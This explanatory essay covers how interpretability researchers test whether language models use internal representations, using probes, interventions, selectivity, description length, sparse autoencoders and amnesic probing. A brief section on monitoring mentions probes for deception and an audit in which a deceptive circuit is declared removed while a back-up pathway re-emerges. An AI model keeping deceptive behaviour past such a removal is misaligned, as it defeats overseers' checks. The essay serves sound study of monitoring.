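# How mechanistic interpretability tests which representations a language model uses

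## The three questions asked of a representation

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. People design the procedure that trains a network but do not choose what it learns, and the result is a very large set of numbers that nobody can simply read. Researchers have spent about a decade looking for recognisable information in the numbers inside language models, which continue a text one piece at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, dates the peak of this search to 2016–2019, when it produced a rich catalogue of what a model's internal state contains. Such a catalogue does not show whether the model uses the information.

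In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably go from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, and a model may well encode "Texas" on the way. But a model that met enough similar sentences in training could also go directly from Dallas to Austin, with "Texas" encoded but unused, or not encoded at all. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both routes operating at once. Both routes produce the same answer, so telling them apart requires examining the model's internal computation.

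### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words, fragments of words or punctuation marks) and looks up a learned vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents this process as a running sum to which each layer adds.

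A layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between token positions: a head working at one position scores that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and adds a weighted mixture of what it found there. The feedforward block, or MLP, works on one position at a time. It compares the current vector with a large number of learned patterns and adds a further vector for each pattern that matches. Leaving out a rescaling step, the arithmetic at one position is

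h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output of layer ℓ + feedforward output of layer ℓ

where h(ℓ) is the hidden state, the vector that the model holds at that position after layer ℓ. Researchers call the running sum itself the residual stream. At the top of the stack the model multiplies the hidden state at the last position by one more learned matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

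The last token of the Dallas prompt is "is", so the model makes its prediction at that position. Either the model computes "Texas" at the position of "Dallas" and an attention head carries the result to the last position, or a head carries "Dallas" to the last position and the model computes the state there. Because layers only add to the sum, whatever a component writes stays in it unless a later component cancels it, so we should expect the sum to contain some information that nothing ever reads.

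### Features as directions

A hidden state of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and a simple way to encode a property is as a direction in that space. Suppose that in a two-dimensional example, the direction φ = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, represents "the state is Texas". For the hidden state h = (5, 5), the strength of the feature is the projection φ·h = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Subtracting 7φ from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose projection on φ is zero. This removes the Texas feature without changing the component perpendicular to φ. Adding a suitable amount of the California direction would then replace Texas with California.

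Researchers look for directions rather than single neurons because, as Barez and colleagues describe, one neuron often responds to several concepts with no obvious connection. A leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, holds that models encode many more features than their hidden states have dimensions. If so, the directions can't all be at right angles to one another, only nearly so, and removing the direction for Texas will slightly disturb some other features. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is also a hypothesis, with a good deal of support, but there are well-documented features that no single direction captures. Even a direction that works may be only one of several encodings of the same concept. For example, if a direction steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, the model may still encode refusal elsewhere.

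Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for structures that both predict a concept and causally affect behaviour related to it. This definition includes the causal effect that an experimenter wants to test for, so it is safer to call any property encoded in hidden states a feature and treat its causal role as a separate question.

### The questions, on the example and in symbols

About "Texas" in the Dallas prompt, an experimenter can ask:

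1. Can one tell from the hidden state that the state is Texas?
2. If one takes Texas out of the hidden state, or puts California in its place, does the model's answer change?
3. If one makes the same edit, does the model's later encoding of the capital change?

Z denotes the state, W the capital, and h the hidden state at a chosen layer and position. The first question is whether Z is decodable from h, meaning that some function g from a stated class of simple classifiers or regressions predicts Z from h across many prompts better than suitable baselines do. Such a function is called a probe, and researchers train it while keeping the model frozen. The prompts have to vary because a probe that always returned Texas would score perfectly on prompts about Dallas alone.

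The second question calls for an intervention, a change to the hidden state during a run, after which the rest of the model computes as usual. Let h* be h with Z removed or replaced, and let m measure the output on prompt x, for instance the probability of "Austin". The quantity of interest is

m(x) − m(x | do(h = h*))

where "do" means that the experimenter sets the value by hand. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, take this difference from the statistics of cause and effect, where it goes by the name of indirect effect, and use it to organise the whole field. A hidden state that stands between prompt and answer is, in their vocabulary, a mediator.

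To answer the third question, we use the same intervention but measure its effect on a later hidden state h′, from which a probe g_W can read the capital. We compare g_W(h′) in the normal run with g_W(h′) under do(h = h*). If the reading changes from Austin to Sacramento, or the probe can no longer read the capital, then W depends on Z in this model on this prompt. This does not show that the model uses W, because the probe establishes only that the capital can be decoded from h′. Testing the full chain from Texas through Austin to the answer requires a second intervention, on W.

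"Later" can mean a higher layer in the same pass through the network, or it can mean a later token, since a model that has produced "Austin" appends it to the text and continues. If the text continues "The state's largest city is", the model needs the information about Texas again, and attention heads at the new positions can fetch it from hidden states at the old ones. The two senses are easy to confuse when a hidden state carries information about text that does not exist yet. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) points out that such information may be preparation for what comes later, or may just be useful for the current prediction.

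### How the answers come apart

The wiring diagrams below show why answering one question does not answer the others. An arrow means that the model computes the thing on the right from the thing on the left. In each row, the edit removes or replaces the model's representation of Texas.

| Wiring | Texas decodable? | Answer changes? | Later encoding of Austin changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas; Dallas → Austin → answer | yes | no | no |
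| Dallas → Texas → answer; Dallas → Austin | yes | yes | no |
| Dallas → Texas → Austin → answer | yes | yes | yes |

In the first row, the model encodes Texas, but no later computation uses it. The second row fits a prompt that asks for the state, where Texas directly determines the answer and Austin is a by-product of the word "Dallas". The last row is the only one in which Texas affects the answer through a further fact. A probe for Texas would succeed equally in all three cases.

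Real models can also combine the first and last rows, using a direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the route through Texas. Removing the Texas representation may then leave the answer unchanged because the direct route is enough, and an experimenter who tried only removal might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use Texas. Replacing Texas with California can reveal a route that removal missed, because the replacement supports Sacramento while the direct route still supports Austin. Researchers who report a negative result therefore have to specify which edit they made.

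Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found such a case in small transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer. They trained the models on strings of nested brackets, where the right closing bracket depends on the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Three quantities were decodable: how deep the nesting was, how far apart two brackets were in the nesting structure, and which opening bracket had to be closed next. Removing the directions for depth did not hurt performance on the harder versions of the task, even though the depth probe's predictions correlated with the true depth at 0.67. Removing a few directions for distance barely hurt performance. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points,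 compared with 1.4 for a randomly chosen link.

Depth and distance apparently do matter, but indirectly, although the earlier result seems to place them in the first row of the table. When Sharma and colleagues edited the vectors that the attention head compares, they found that the same directions help determine where the head attends. The two results need not conflict, because a quantity can guide the head's choice of link and be dispensable once the head has made that choice. An edit made after the head has run is too late to change where it attends.

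The bracket models are tiny, and the task rewards finding one matching token, which may favour this kind of split. Larger models also show it, though not uniformly. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that the relation between a concept and its parent category was linearly decodable in all four models tested. In two Llama models the corresponding directions also had a fair amount of control over the next word, but in Qwen3 14B they often had little. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) examines a transformer in which the intermediate quantities of a plausible algorithm are clearly decodable, but the tested routes do not carry them to the output.

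### Harding's criteria

One tradition in the philosophy of cognitive science, associated with Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, ties what an internal state represents to its function. As *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) summarises this view, what a state represents depends partly on how the downstream parts of the system use it, as well as on what brought it about. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned ideas of this kind into tests for language models. She treats the part of the model before h as an encoder and the part after it as a decoder, and proposes that the hidden states represent Z, relative to a given task, if they meet three criteria.

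The first question is whether the hidden states h carry information about Z, which Harding tests with a probe. The mutual information between Z and h is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), the uncertainty about Z minus the uncertainty that remains after seeing h. A probe's expected loss L (its cross-entropy, in the same units) is never lower than H(Z | h), so I(Z; h) is at least H(Z) − L. A probe with a loss below H(Z) therefore shows that h carries information about Z, but a worse probe doesn't show that the information is absent, because a better probe might exist.

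The second criterion, use, matches the second question. The system must use the information to perform the task. Harding tests this by reducing the information about Z in h while changing other properties as little as possible, then checking that the output gets worse "in an expected way". For example, suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If an edit that removes grammatical number makes the two about equally likely, that is evidence that the model uses number. If the model switches to "was" instead, the edit has probably damaged something else. On the Dallas prompt, removing Texas should spread the model's probability across different state capitals, without making it predict words that aren't capitals.

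Harding's remaining criterion is that the hidden state could in principle misrepresent Z. Suppose a model completes the Dallas prompt with "Oklahoma City". It may have encoded the wrong state, or it may have encoded Texas and then failed to find the capital. Harding's test is to correct the encoding of Z to its true value and see whether the output improves. If writing Texas into h produces "Austin", the error was in h. If the answer is still wrong, the error probably occurs later in the model. This test applies the replacement version of the second question to a case where the model fails.

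No criterion corresponds to the third question, although Harding comes close to it. She observes that rival explanations of a model imply different effects of editing Z on probes for other properties at later layers. She also warns that back-up mechanisms between an early layer and the output can cancel the effect of an edit, and suggests measuring the effect on each following layer. An experimenter who looks only at the final answer could miss a dependency that is clear two layers after the edit.

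Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts criteria close to information and use but rejects the misrepresentation criterion. Yetman argues that accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure, since a map of Toronto that is right only about the highways works for a driver who stays on them, while a driver who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably go wrong. Yetman also objects to tying representation to a single task, since a map should help explain trips between any two points in the city. This second objection matters more for experiments. A test on the Dallas prompt shows at most that the model uses Texas to answer that prompt. Showing that the model represents which state a city is in requires the same result on other prompts where the state matters.

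### Monitoring and editing

The distinction matters when monitoring a model for signs of trouble. A probe takes little compute to run, and a probe for deception, for example, could serve as an alarm. Barez and colleagues note that checking whether such a detection is a false alarm takes targeted interventions, and *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) likewise warns against inferring that a model uses a feature because a probe can read it. A probe for a feature the model doesn't use can still be useful, since the feature may still correlate with the behaviour. But nothing in the model's computation links the two, and the correlation may fail on inputs unlike the probe's training data.

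Editing has a stricter requirement, because the edited copy must feed the computation one wants to change. Changing a copy of "Texas" that the model doesn't use has no effect, and changing one that feeds only the direct answer doesn't change the capital or whatever the model derives from it. Even when the model does use a representation, editing it may not control the behaviour. Barez and colleagues give the example of an audit in which the circuit for a deceptive behaviour is declared removed, although a back-up pathway has emerged since the removal.

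## Reading facts from hidden states with probes, from 2016

Most of what researchers know about the contents of hidden states comes from probes. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word vectors. Within about three years, many groups were applying it to whole networks, well before researchers had agreed on what a good score means.

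### Training and scoring a probe

An experimenter who wants a probe for the state in prompts like the Dallas one runs the frozen model on prompts about several hundred cities. For each prompt the experimenter saves the hidden state h at one layer and one token position, and labels it with the correct state. A linear probe then computes

p(Z | h) = softmax(Wh + b)

The matrix W has one row of weights per U.S. state, so Wh + b gives each state a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b to lower the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct label. Researchers judge the probe on hidden states not used in training. If Dallas appears in both the training and test sets, the probe can succeed by recognising Dallas, so careful experimenters keep the cities in the test set out of the training set.

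In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) set out this recipe for image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. They favored linear probes because the training problem has no local minima worse than the global one. A classifier's last layer is also linear, so a linear probe measures how close an earlier layer's output is to a form the last layer could use. In ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, the probes' error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% after the last block, and rarely rose between layers.

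Language researchers often called their probes diagnostic classifiers and drew strong conclusions from their accuracy. According to Belinkov, many took high accuracy to show that a network stores a property, and some took it to show how the network performs its task. They took low accuracy to show that the property was absent. Hupkes and colleagues argued in 2018 that a linear probe reveals features the network uses, while a more complex probe might infer features it does not use.

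The most ambitious of these early probes looked for grammar. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether hidden states encode the whole syntax tree of a sentence, the diagram that links each word to the word it depends on. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", "chef" is one link away from "was", while "store" is four links away despite standing right next to it. The probe is a matrix B, which training adjusts until

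‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between word i and word j

These distances are enough to reconstruct the tree, except for the direction of its links, because words at distance one are neighbours. Hewitt and Manning found such a matrix for ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks, and for BERT, an early transformer, but not for their baselines. Neither model was trained on syntax trees. A companion post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, concludes, more cautiously than much of the literature of the time, that the model encodes syntax in a form this kind of probe can extract.

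### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe learns from labelled examples, so its accuracy might reflect what the probe learned rather than what the model encodes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. Their real task was to label each word in a text as a singular noun, an adjective and so on, from a set of 45 tags. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appears. No model has a reason to learn these random tags. A probe can get them right only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They define

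selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table gives their results for ELMo, in percent and percentage points. The untrained network is a recurrent layer with random weights on top of ELMo's trained word vectors.

| Hidden states | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo layer 1 | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 1 | one hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
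| ELMo layer 1 | one hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| ELMo layer 2 | linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The first three probes have about the same accuracy, but the one with 1,000 hidden units learned random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% is poor evidence about ELMo. Barez and colleagues are similarly cautious about low selectivity, which they say leaves open whether the property or something incidental produced the score. Shrinking a probe's hidden layer reliably helped, but dropout, then the most popular way of restraining a probe, did not.

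In the last two rows, a probe on a network that has learned nothing about context comes within 0.3 points of the accuracy of a probe on ELMo's second layer. Judged by accuracy alone, the second layer might seem to add nothing. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that word identity, a strong clue to the tag, is easier to read from the untrained network, and that the probe on layer 2 has to rely more on information ELMo computed from context. For the same reason, it is unclear which ELMo layer represents parts of speech better, since layer 1 has higher accuracy and layer 2 has higher selectivity. Claims about the order in which layers encode properties depend on comparisons like this one.

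Control tasks also have problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced the trained classifier with a prompt to the model. This method scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. It was the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, but the paper's other tests gave the opposite result. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that hidden states can't contain the answers to a random task. In a sense they can, because each word determines its random tag and the hidden state encodes the word. Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of single words but are hard to extend to properties of whole sentences.

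Researchers now tend to design controls to test for the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on hidden states from the written reasoning of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes predicted whether inserting a state into another run would recover the answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes scored higher than this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 for LLaMA and 0.26 for Qwen, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

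### Properties the model did not need

Probes can also score well on untrained networks other than ELMo. Alain and Bengio had already found that in a small network for recognising handwritten digits, random layers alone cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Random layers mix and stretch their input, which often makes it easier to classify.

After training, hidden states can also encode a property that doesn't help with the task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one network, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the judgement. They froze this network and trained a probe to tell past from present in new sentences. The probe scored 82.8%, compared with 82.9% for a probe on a network trained on the same amount of ordinary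 data and 50% for guessing.

Most of the information about tense came from the word vectors, which Ravichander and colleagues had taken from another system. When they started from random word vectors, in networks trained on the full data, the tense score fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. The lower score is still above chance. In an experiment with artificial data, they also found that networks encoded a property even when it was noise with respect to the task.

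These were small recurrent networks with one narrow task. A language model predicts all kinds of text, and tense helps with some of it, so it is harder to say which information the model doesn't need. But the same problem arises on any particular prompt, because most of what the model encodes about the prompt has no bearing on the next word.

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, tried to isolate the part of a probe's accuracy that comes from the model's training. They used a transformer trained on short programs that steer a robot around a grid. The training text gave only the first and last state of the grid, and the probe had to recover the states in between. As a control, they trained the probe to recover the states that would result if the commands had different meanings, which they chose to be no harder to probe. If the probe does better on the true meanings, some of its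 accuracy must come from what the model learned. By this test, the model had learned the intermediate states of the grid. This guarantee is stronger than the one selectivity offers, but the method needs a world whose rules researchers can change. That is difficult with natural language, since, as they point out, it's hard to say what English text would look like if "dog" were not a noun.

### The argument from the data processing inequality

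Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that probing rested on a confusion. If probing measures how much information a hidden state h carries about a property Z, which is the mutual information I(Z; h), we know the answer before training any probe. Their argument uses the data processing inequality, a theorem that no computation on a variable can add information about something else.

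1. The model computes its hidden states h from the input text x and nothing else, so I(Z; h) ≤ I(Z; x).
2. Suppose that no two texts produce the same hidden states. Then some function recovers x from h, and the same theorem gives I(Z; x) ≤ I(Z; h).
3. Therefore I(Z; h) = I(Z; x). The hidden states carry exactly as much information about the property as the text does.

The assumption in step 2 is mild, since hidden states are long lists of real numbers and two texts are very unlikely to produce exactly the same one. In the Dallas prompt, the word "Dallas" already determines that the state is Texas. A hidden state that only identifies the word therefore contains all the information about the state, and a large probe with enough training data could learn for itself which state each city is in. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and one that finds the property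 in the model. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that experimenters should use the most accurate probe they can build, because it gives the tightest estimate. They also concluded that penalising memorisation, as selectivity does, makes little sense when memorising words is a large part of knowing a language.

Pimentel and colleagues then compared BERT with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context. For English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. Knowing the fastText vector reduced it to 0.39 bits and knowing BERT's hidden state reduced it to 0.23, so context contributed just 0.16 bits. In six of the eleven languages, BERT did slightly worse than fastText. This should be impossible under the theorem, since BERT's hidden states also identify the word. They attributed the result to how hard it is to learn to extract the word's identity from the hidden state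 with limited data. So the equality holds for an ideal probe, but actual probes differ in ways the theorem doesn't account for. They called for a proper definition of ease of extraction.

### Measuring ease of extraction

In 2016, Alain and Bengio used a photograph of a lion to illustrate that the usefulness of information depends on its form. A printout of the image file's bytes contains at least as much information as the picture, but only the picture lets a person recognize the lion in time to run. Like that person, and unlike an ideal probe, a model's later layers have limited capacity, so they can use information only if it comes in a suitable form.

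One way to make this precise is usable information, a proposal from Xu and colleagues in 2020 that Pimentel and colleagues mention as a possible definition. It replaces the ideal probe with the best one from a stated class V:

I_V(h → Z) = H(Z) − min L(g), over all probes g in V

where L(g) is the expected cross-entropy of probe g. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. For a restricted class it behaves differently, because computation can increase it. Take two random bits a and b, and let Z be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The pair (a, b) determines Z completely, so the mutual information is one bit. But no linear probe on (a, b) does better than guessing, and the linearly usable information is zero. Now let a layer of the model compute the product ab and add it to the hidden state. Since Z = a + b − 2ab, a linear probe succeeds and the usable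 information rises to one bit. The layer has added no information about Z in Pimentel and colleagues' sense, yet it has done the work of making Z accessible.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured the effort of extraction instead. Imagine a sender who has the hidden states and their labels, and a receiver who has only the hidden states. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. Before each block, both sides train the same probe on everything sent so far, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. With K possible labels and t₁ examples in the first block, the total cost in bits is

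L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(correct label | h)

where the sum runs over all later examples and p comes from the probe trained on the preceding blocks.

Suppose there are 100 prompts, half about Texas and half about California, split into blocks of 10, 30 and 60. The first block takes 10 bits, one per label. If training on those ten examples is enough for the probe to give the correct state a probability of 0.8, the next 30 labels take 30 × 0.32 = 9.7 bits. If training on all 40 raises the probability to 0.95, the last 60 take 60 × 0.074 = 4.4 bits, and the total is about 24 bits. At another layer, the probe might still give each state a probability of 0.5 after ten examples and reach 0.8 only after 40. The total would then be 10 + 30 + 19.3, or about 59 bits. After training on all 100 prompts, the two probes could have the same accuracy, but the difference in description length would still show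 that the state is easier to read at the layer with the shorter description.

On ELMo's first layer, the description length was 96 kilobits for real part-of-speech tags and 515 for random tags, while the accuracies were 97.5% and 91.9%. On the word vectors beneath that layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags, but they still took nearly twice as many bits. Across ten probe designs on those word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags eight times, but their description length was never shorter. Trained and untrained networks also differed more clearly in description length than in accuracy. In a separate test on ELMo, the accuracies were 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the untrained one, and the description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

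The theorem still holds, but a probe now measures the form in which the model has put the information, rather than the amount. That form depends on the class of probe, so a reported result means little unless the class is also given.

### Reading without labels

A probe can find only what the experimenter thought to label. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no labels and no training. It takes the matrix U that the model uses at the top of the stack to score the vocabulary, and applies it to a hidden state from a lower layer:

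scores = U · norm(h(ℓ))

where norm is the model's final rescaling step. If "Texas" gets the highest score at the position of "Dallas" in a middle layer, the hidden state points in the direction that would make the model output "Texas" if the stack ended there.

At the last token position, this reading is fairly close to causal evidence. Apart from the rescaling, the final hidden state is h(ℓ) plus whatever later layers add, so a component of h(ℓ) that favours "Austin" will keep favouring it unless a later layer cancels it. The reading is much weaker evidence at the position of "Dallas", because the model is predicting the next token there and "Texas" is a likely continuation of "Dallas," in ordinary text. The high score for "Texas" may have nothing to do with finding a capital, and there may be no attention head that carries the information to the end of the prompt. A reading without "Texas"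 is also weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it, because lower layers may encode Texas in directions that U does not read. Later variants, including the Jacobian lens, transform the hidden state before reading it.

Sparse autoencoders look for the whole set of features at once. Such an autoencoder is a small second network, which researchers train on a large number of hidden states. In its basic form it computes

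f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ) and ĥ = W_d f + b_d

and training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ. ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The list f usually has many more entries than h, and the penalty λ pushes most of them to zero, so the network has to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions out of a large dictionary. That is roughly the structure the superposition hypothesis predicts. Researchers then collect the passages on which an entry of f is largest, and if they all concern Texas, they label it "Texas".

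A feature's label describes the text that the feature correlates with. The training objective doesn't include the model's output, so reconstructing a direction that no later layer uses lowers the error as much as reconstructing one that determines the answer. A feature labelled "Texas" is therefore evidence only that the model encodes something about Texas, as a successful probe would be. The experimenter doesn't have to choose the property in advance, but a person or another model has to guess the label from examples, which adds a new source of error.

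### Dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots of apparent brain activity that matched the pictures. The standard analysis tested thousands of spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because many of its methods produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights. For example, it cites Heap and colleagues, who found apparently interpretable sparse-autoencoder features in untrained transformers.

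The remedy it proposes is a significance test. Run the full analysis on the real model, then on B copies with random weights, and compute

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 copies match the real model, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none does, p is 1/101. Twenty copies are enough to get below the customary 0.05 if none of them matches.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three standard probing experiments, each with 100 random copies. Linear probes for whether a film review is positive beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of BERT, but they were not statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech were distinguishable only at the middle layers. In the third experiment, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the hidden states of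 Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The random copies kept the trained word vectors and had random weights only in the layers above. Most of the location information the probe found was already in the word vectors, which alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to 38%. The trained layers raised it slightly, and by the last layer the real model was about 25 standard deviations above the random copies.

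A layer that fails the test may still encode the property, as the paper itself warns. Part-of-speech information is already in the word vectors and survives a pass through random layers, so comparing the model with a random copy that keeps those vectors measures only what the trained layers add. Shuffling the labels checks only whether the hidden states have some relation to the property. The models tested are small and old by 2026 standards, and the same margins may not hold for current ones. But the test is easy to run, and without it, a claim that a model has learned to represent something is hard to believe.

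The paper describes passing the test as a low bar. It identifies a separate error, the habit of reporting that a network computes a concept when the probe has only shown that the concept can be decoded. Using more random copies in the test will not fix this error.

### What a probe result supports

With good controls, an experimenter can report, for example, that a linear probe recovers which state a city is in from layer 12 at the city's position, for cities outside the probe's training set, and does much better than from the word vectors or from the same network with random layers. This is a claim about what training did to the model, and it gives the next experimenter a layer and position at which to intervene.

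A probe's score doesn't show whether the model uses the property. Belinkov points out that the model and the probe are trained separately, and that the score doesn't reflect the task the model performs. The indirect evidence is mixed. In one study Belinkov cites, models tended to rely on properties with short description lengths. In another, the layers with the best probe scores were not the ones that mattered when researchers trained the model further on the same property.

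Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, used selectivity to measure how decodable twelve properties were throughout the training of two Pythia models. They also measured how much small changes along each probe's directions affected the model's prediction error, compared with changes along a control probe's directions. For parts of speech, this effect peaked early and then declined, while the probe's score rose and stayed high. A probe's score can therefore stay steady while the model's predictions come to depend more or less on the information the probe decodes.

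A failed probe is even weaker evidence, because the property may be present in a form that this class of probe can't read, like the two bits above before the model multiplies them. Hewitt and Liang saw a milder case when they probed for the links in syntax trees. A probe limited to simple products of two hidden states found 89.0% of the links and one with a hidden layer found 92.3%, though the second was also much better at memorising. The information may also be at another token position or spread over several, or the probe may have had too few training examples. Amnesic probing and its successors delete a property from the hidden states and check the deletion by training a new probe. Even if the new probe fails, a later layer of the model may still be able to read what is left.

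## Removing information to see whether the answer suffers, from 2018

Before researchers tried deleting the information a probe reads, some tried correcting it. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied a recurrent language model, which processes a sentence word by word and carries its hidden state forward. English verbs agree in number with their subjects, and the model sometimes chose the wrong verb form when other nouns came between subject and verb. They trained probes to predict singular or plural from the hidden state. The probes did worse on sentences where the model later chose the wrong verb form, even at the subject, before any of the other nouns had appeared.

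They therefore paused the model just after the subject and changed the hidden state h to

h − 0.5 · ∂L/∂h

where L is the probe's error against the correct number. This small step makes the probe's prediction more accurate. The model then processed the rest of the sentence as usual. It preferred the right verb form in 85.4% of sentences, up from 78.1%, and in 75.6% of grammatical nonsense sentences, up from 70.7%. Its predictions for the other words hardly changed. So the model does use the directions that the probe found. But the edit supplied the right answer, and it can't show how much the model relies on number in sentences it already gets right. To find that out, an experimenter has to take the information away.

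### Iterative nullspace projection

A linear probe with weights W reads a hidden state only along the directions in the rows of W. If we remove the part of h that lies along those directions, the probe gives the same output for every input. What remains lies in the nullspace of W, the set of vectors x for which Wx = 0. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, turned this into a procedure called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP:

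1. Train a linear probe for the property on the hidden states.
2. Project every hidden state onto the probe's nullspace. If the property has two values, the probe has one weight vector w, and the projection of h is h − w(w·h)/(w·w).
3. Train a new probe on the projected states. If it beats guessing the most common label, go back to step 2.

A two-dimensional example shows why one round may not be enough. There are four prompts, a question and a statement about Texas and a question and a statement about California. The first coordinate of the hidden state is +1 for a question and −1 for a statement. The second coordinate equals the first plus 1 for Texas, or the first minus 1 for California.

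| Prompt | Hidden state | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, question | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) |
| California, question | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| Texas, statement | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) |
| California, statement | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) |

The best first probe has w = (−1, 1), because the second coordinate minus the first is +1 for Texas and −1 for California. Projecting onto its nullspace replaces both coordinates with their average. A new probe that predicts "Texas" only when this average is above 1 still gets three of the four prompts right, so INLP runs a second round and removes the only remaining direction, (1, 1). After that, no probe can recover the state, but the phrasing has also been unintentionally removed.

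Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so INLP never has to delete all of them, but it can still delete many. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds to remove gender from a set of word vectors, and a linear probe's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%. A probe with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test what information BERT needs to predict words. They deleted one grammatical property at a time from the last layer's hidden states, passed the edited states to the step that chooses a word, and counted how often the choice was right. In the main experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy before any deletion was 94%. Because any deletion may lower accuracy, they also deleted the same number of randomly chosen directions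 as a control. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Property | Directions deleted | Probe before deletion | Word prediction after deletion | Word prediction after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named-entity type | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
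| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Deleting the coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on) lowered accuracy by 32 points, while the random control lowered it by about 4. Deleting dependency labels, which mark a word's role as, say, subject or object, lowered accuracy further, but INLP had to delete 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions to do it, and deleting that many at random lowered accuracy almost as much. Elazar and colleagues then gave the model the true labels back and retrained its output step. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse parts of speech but only to 74% for dependency labels, so INLP must have removed other useful information along with the dependency labels.

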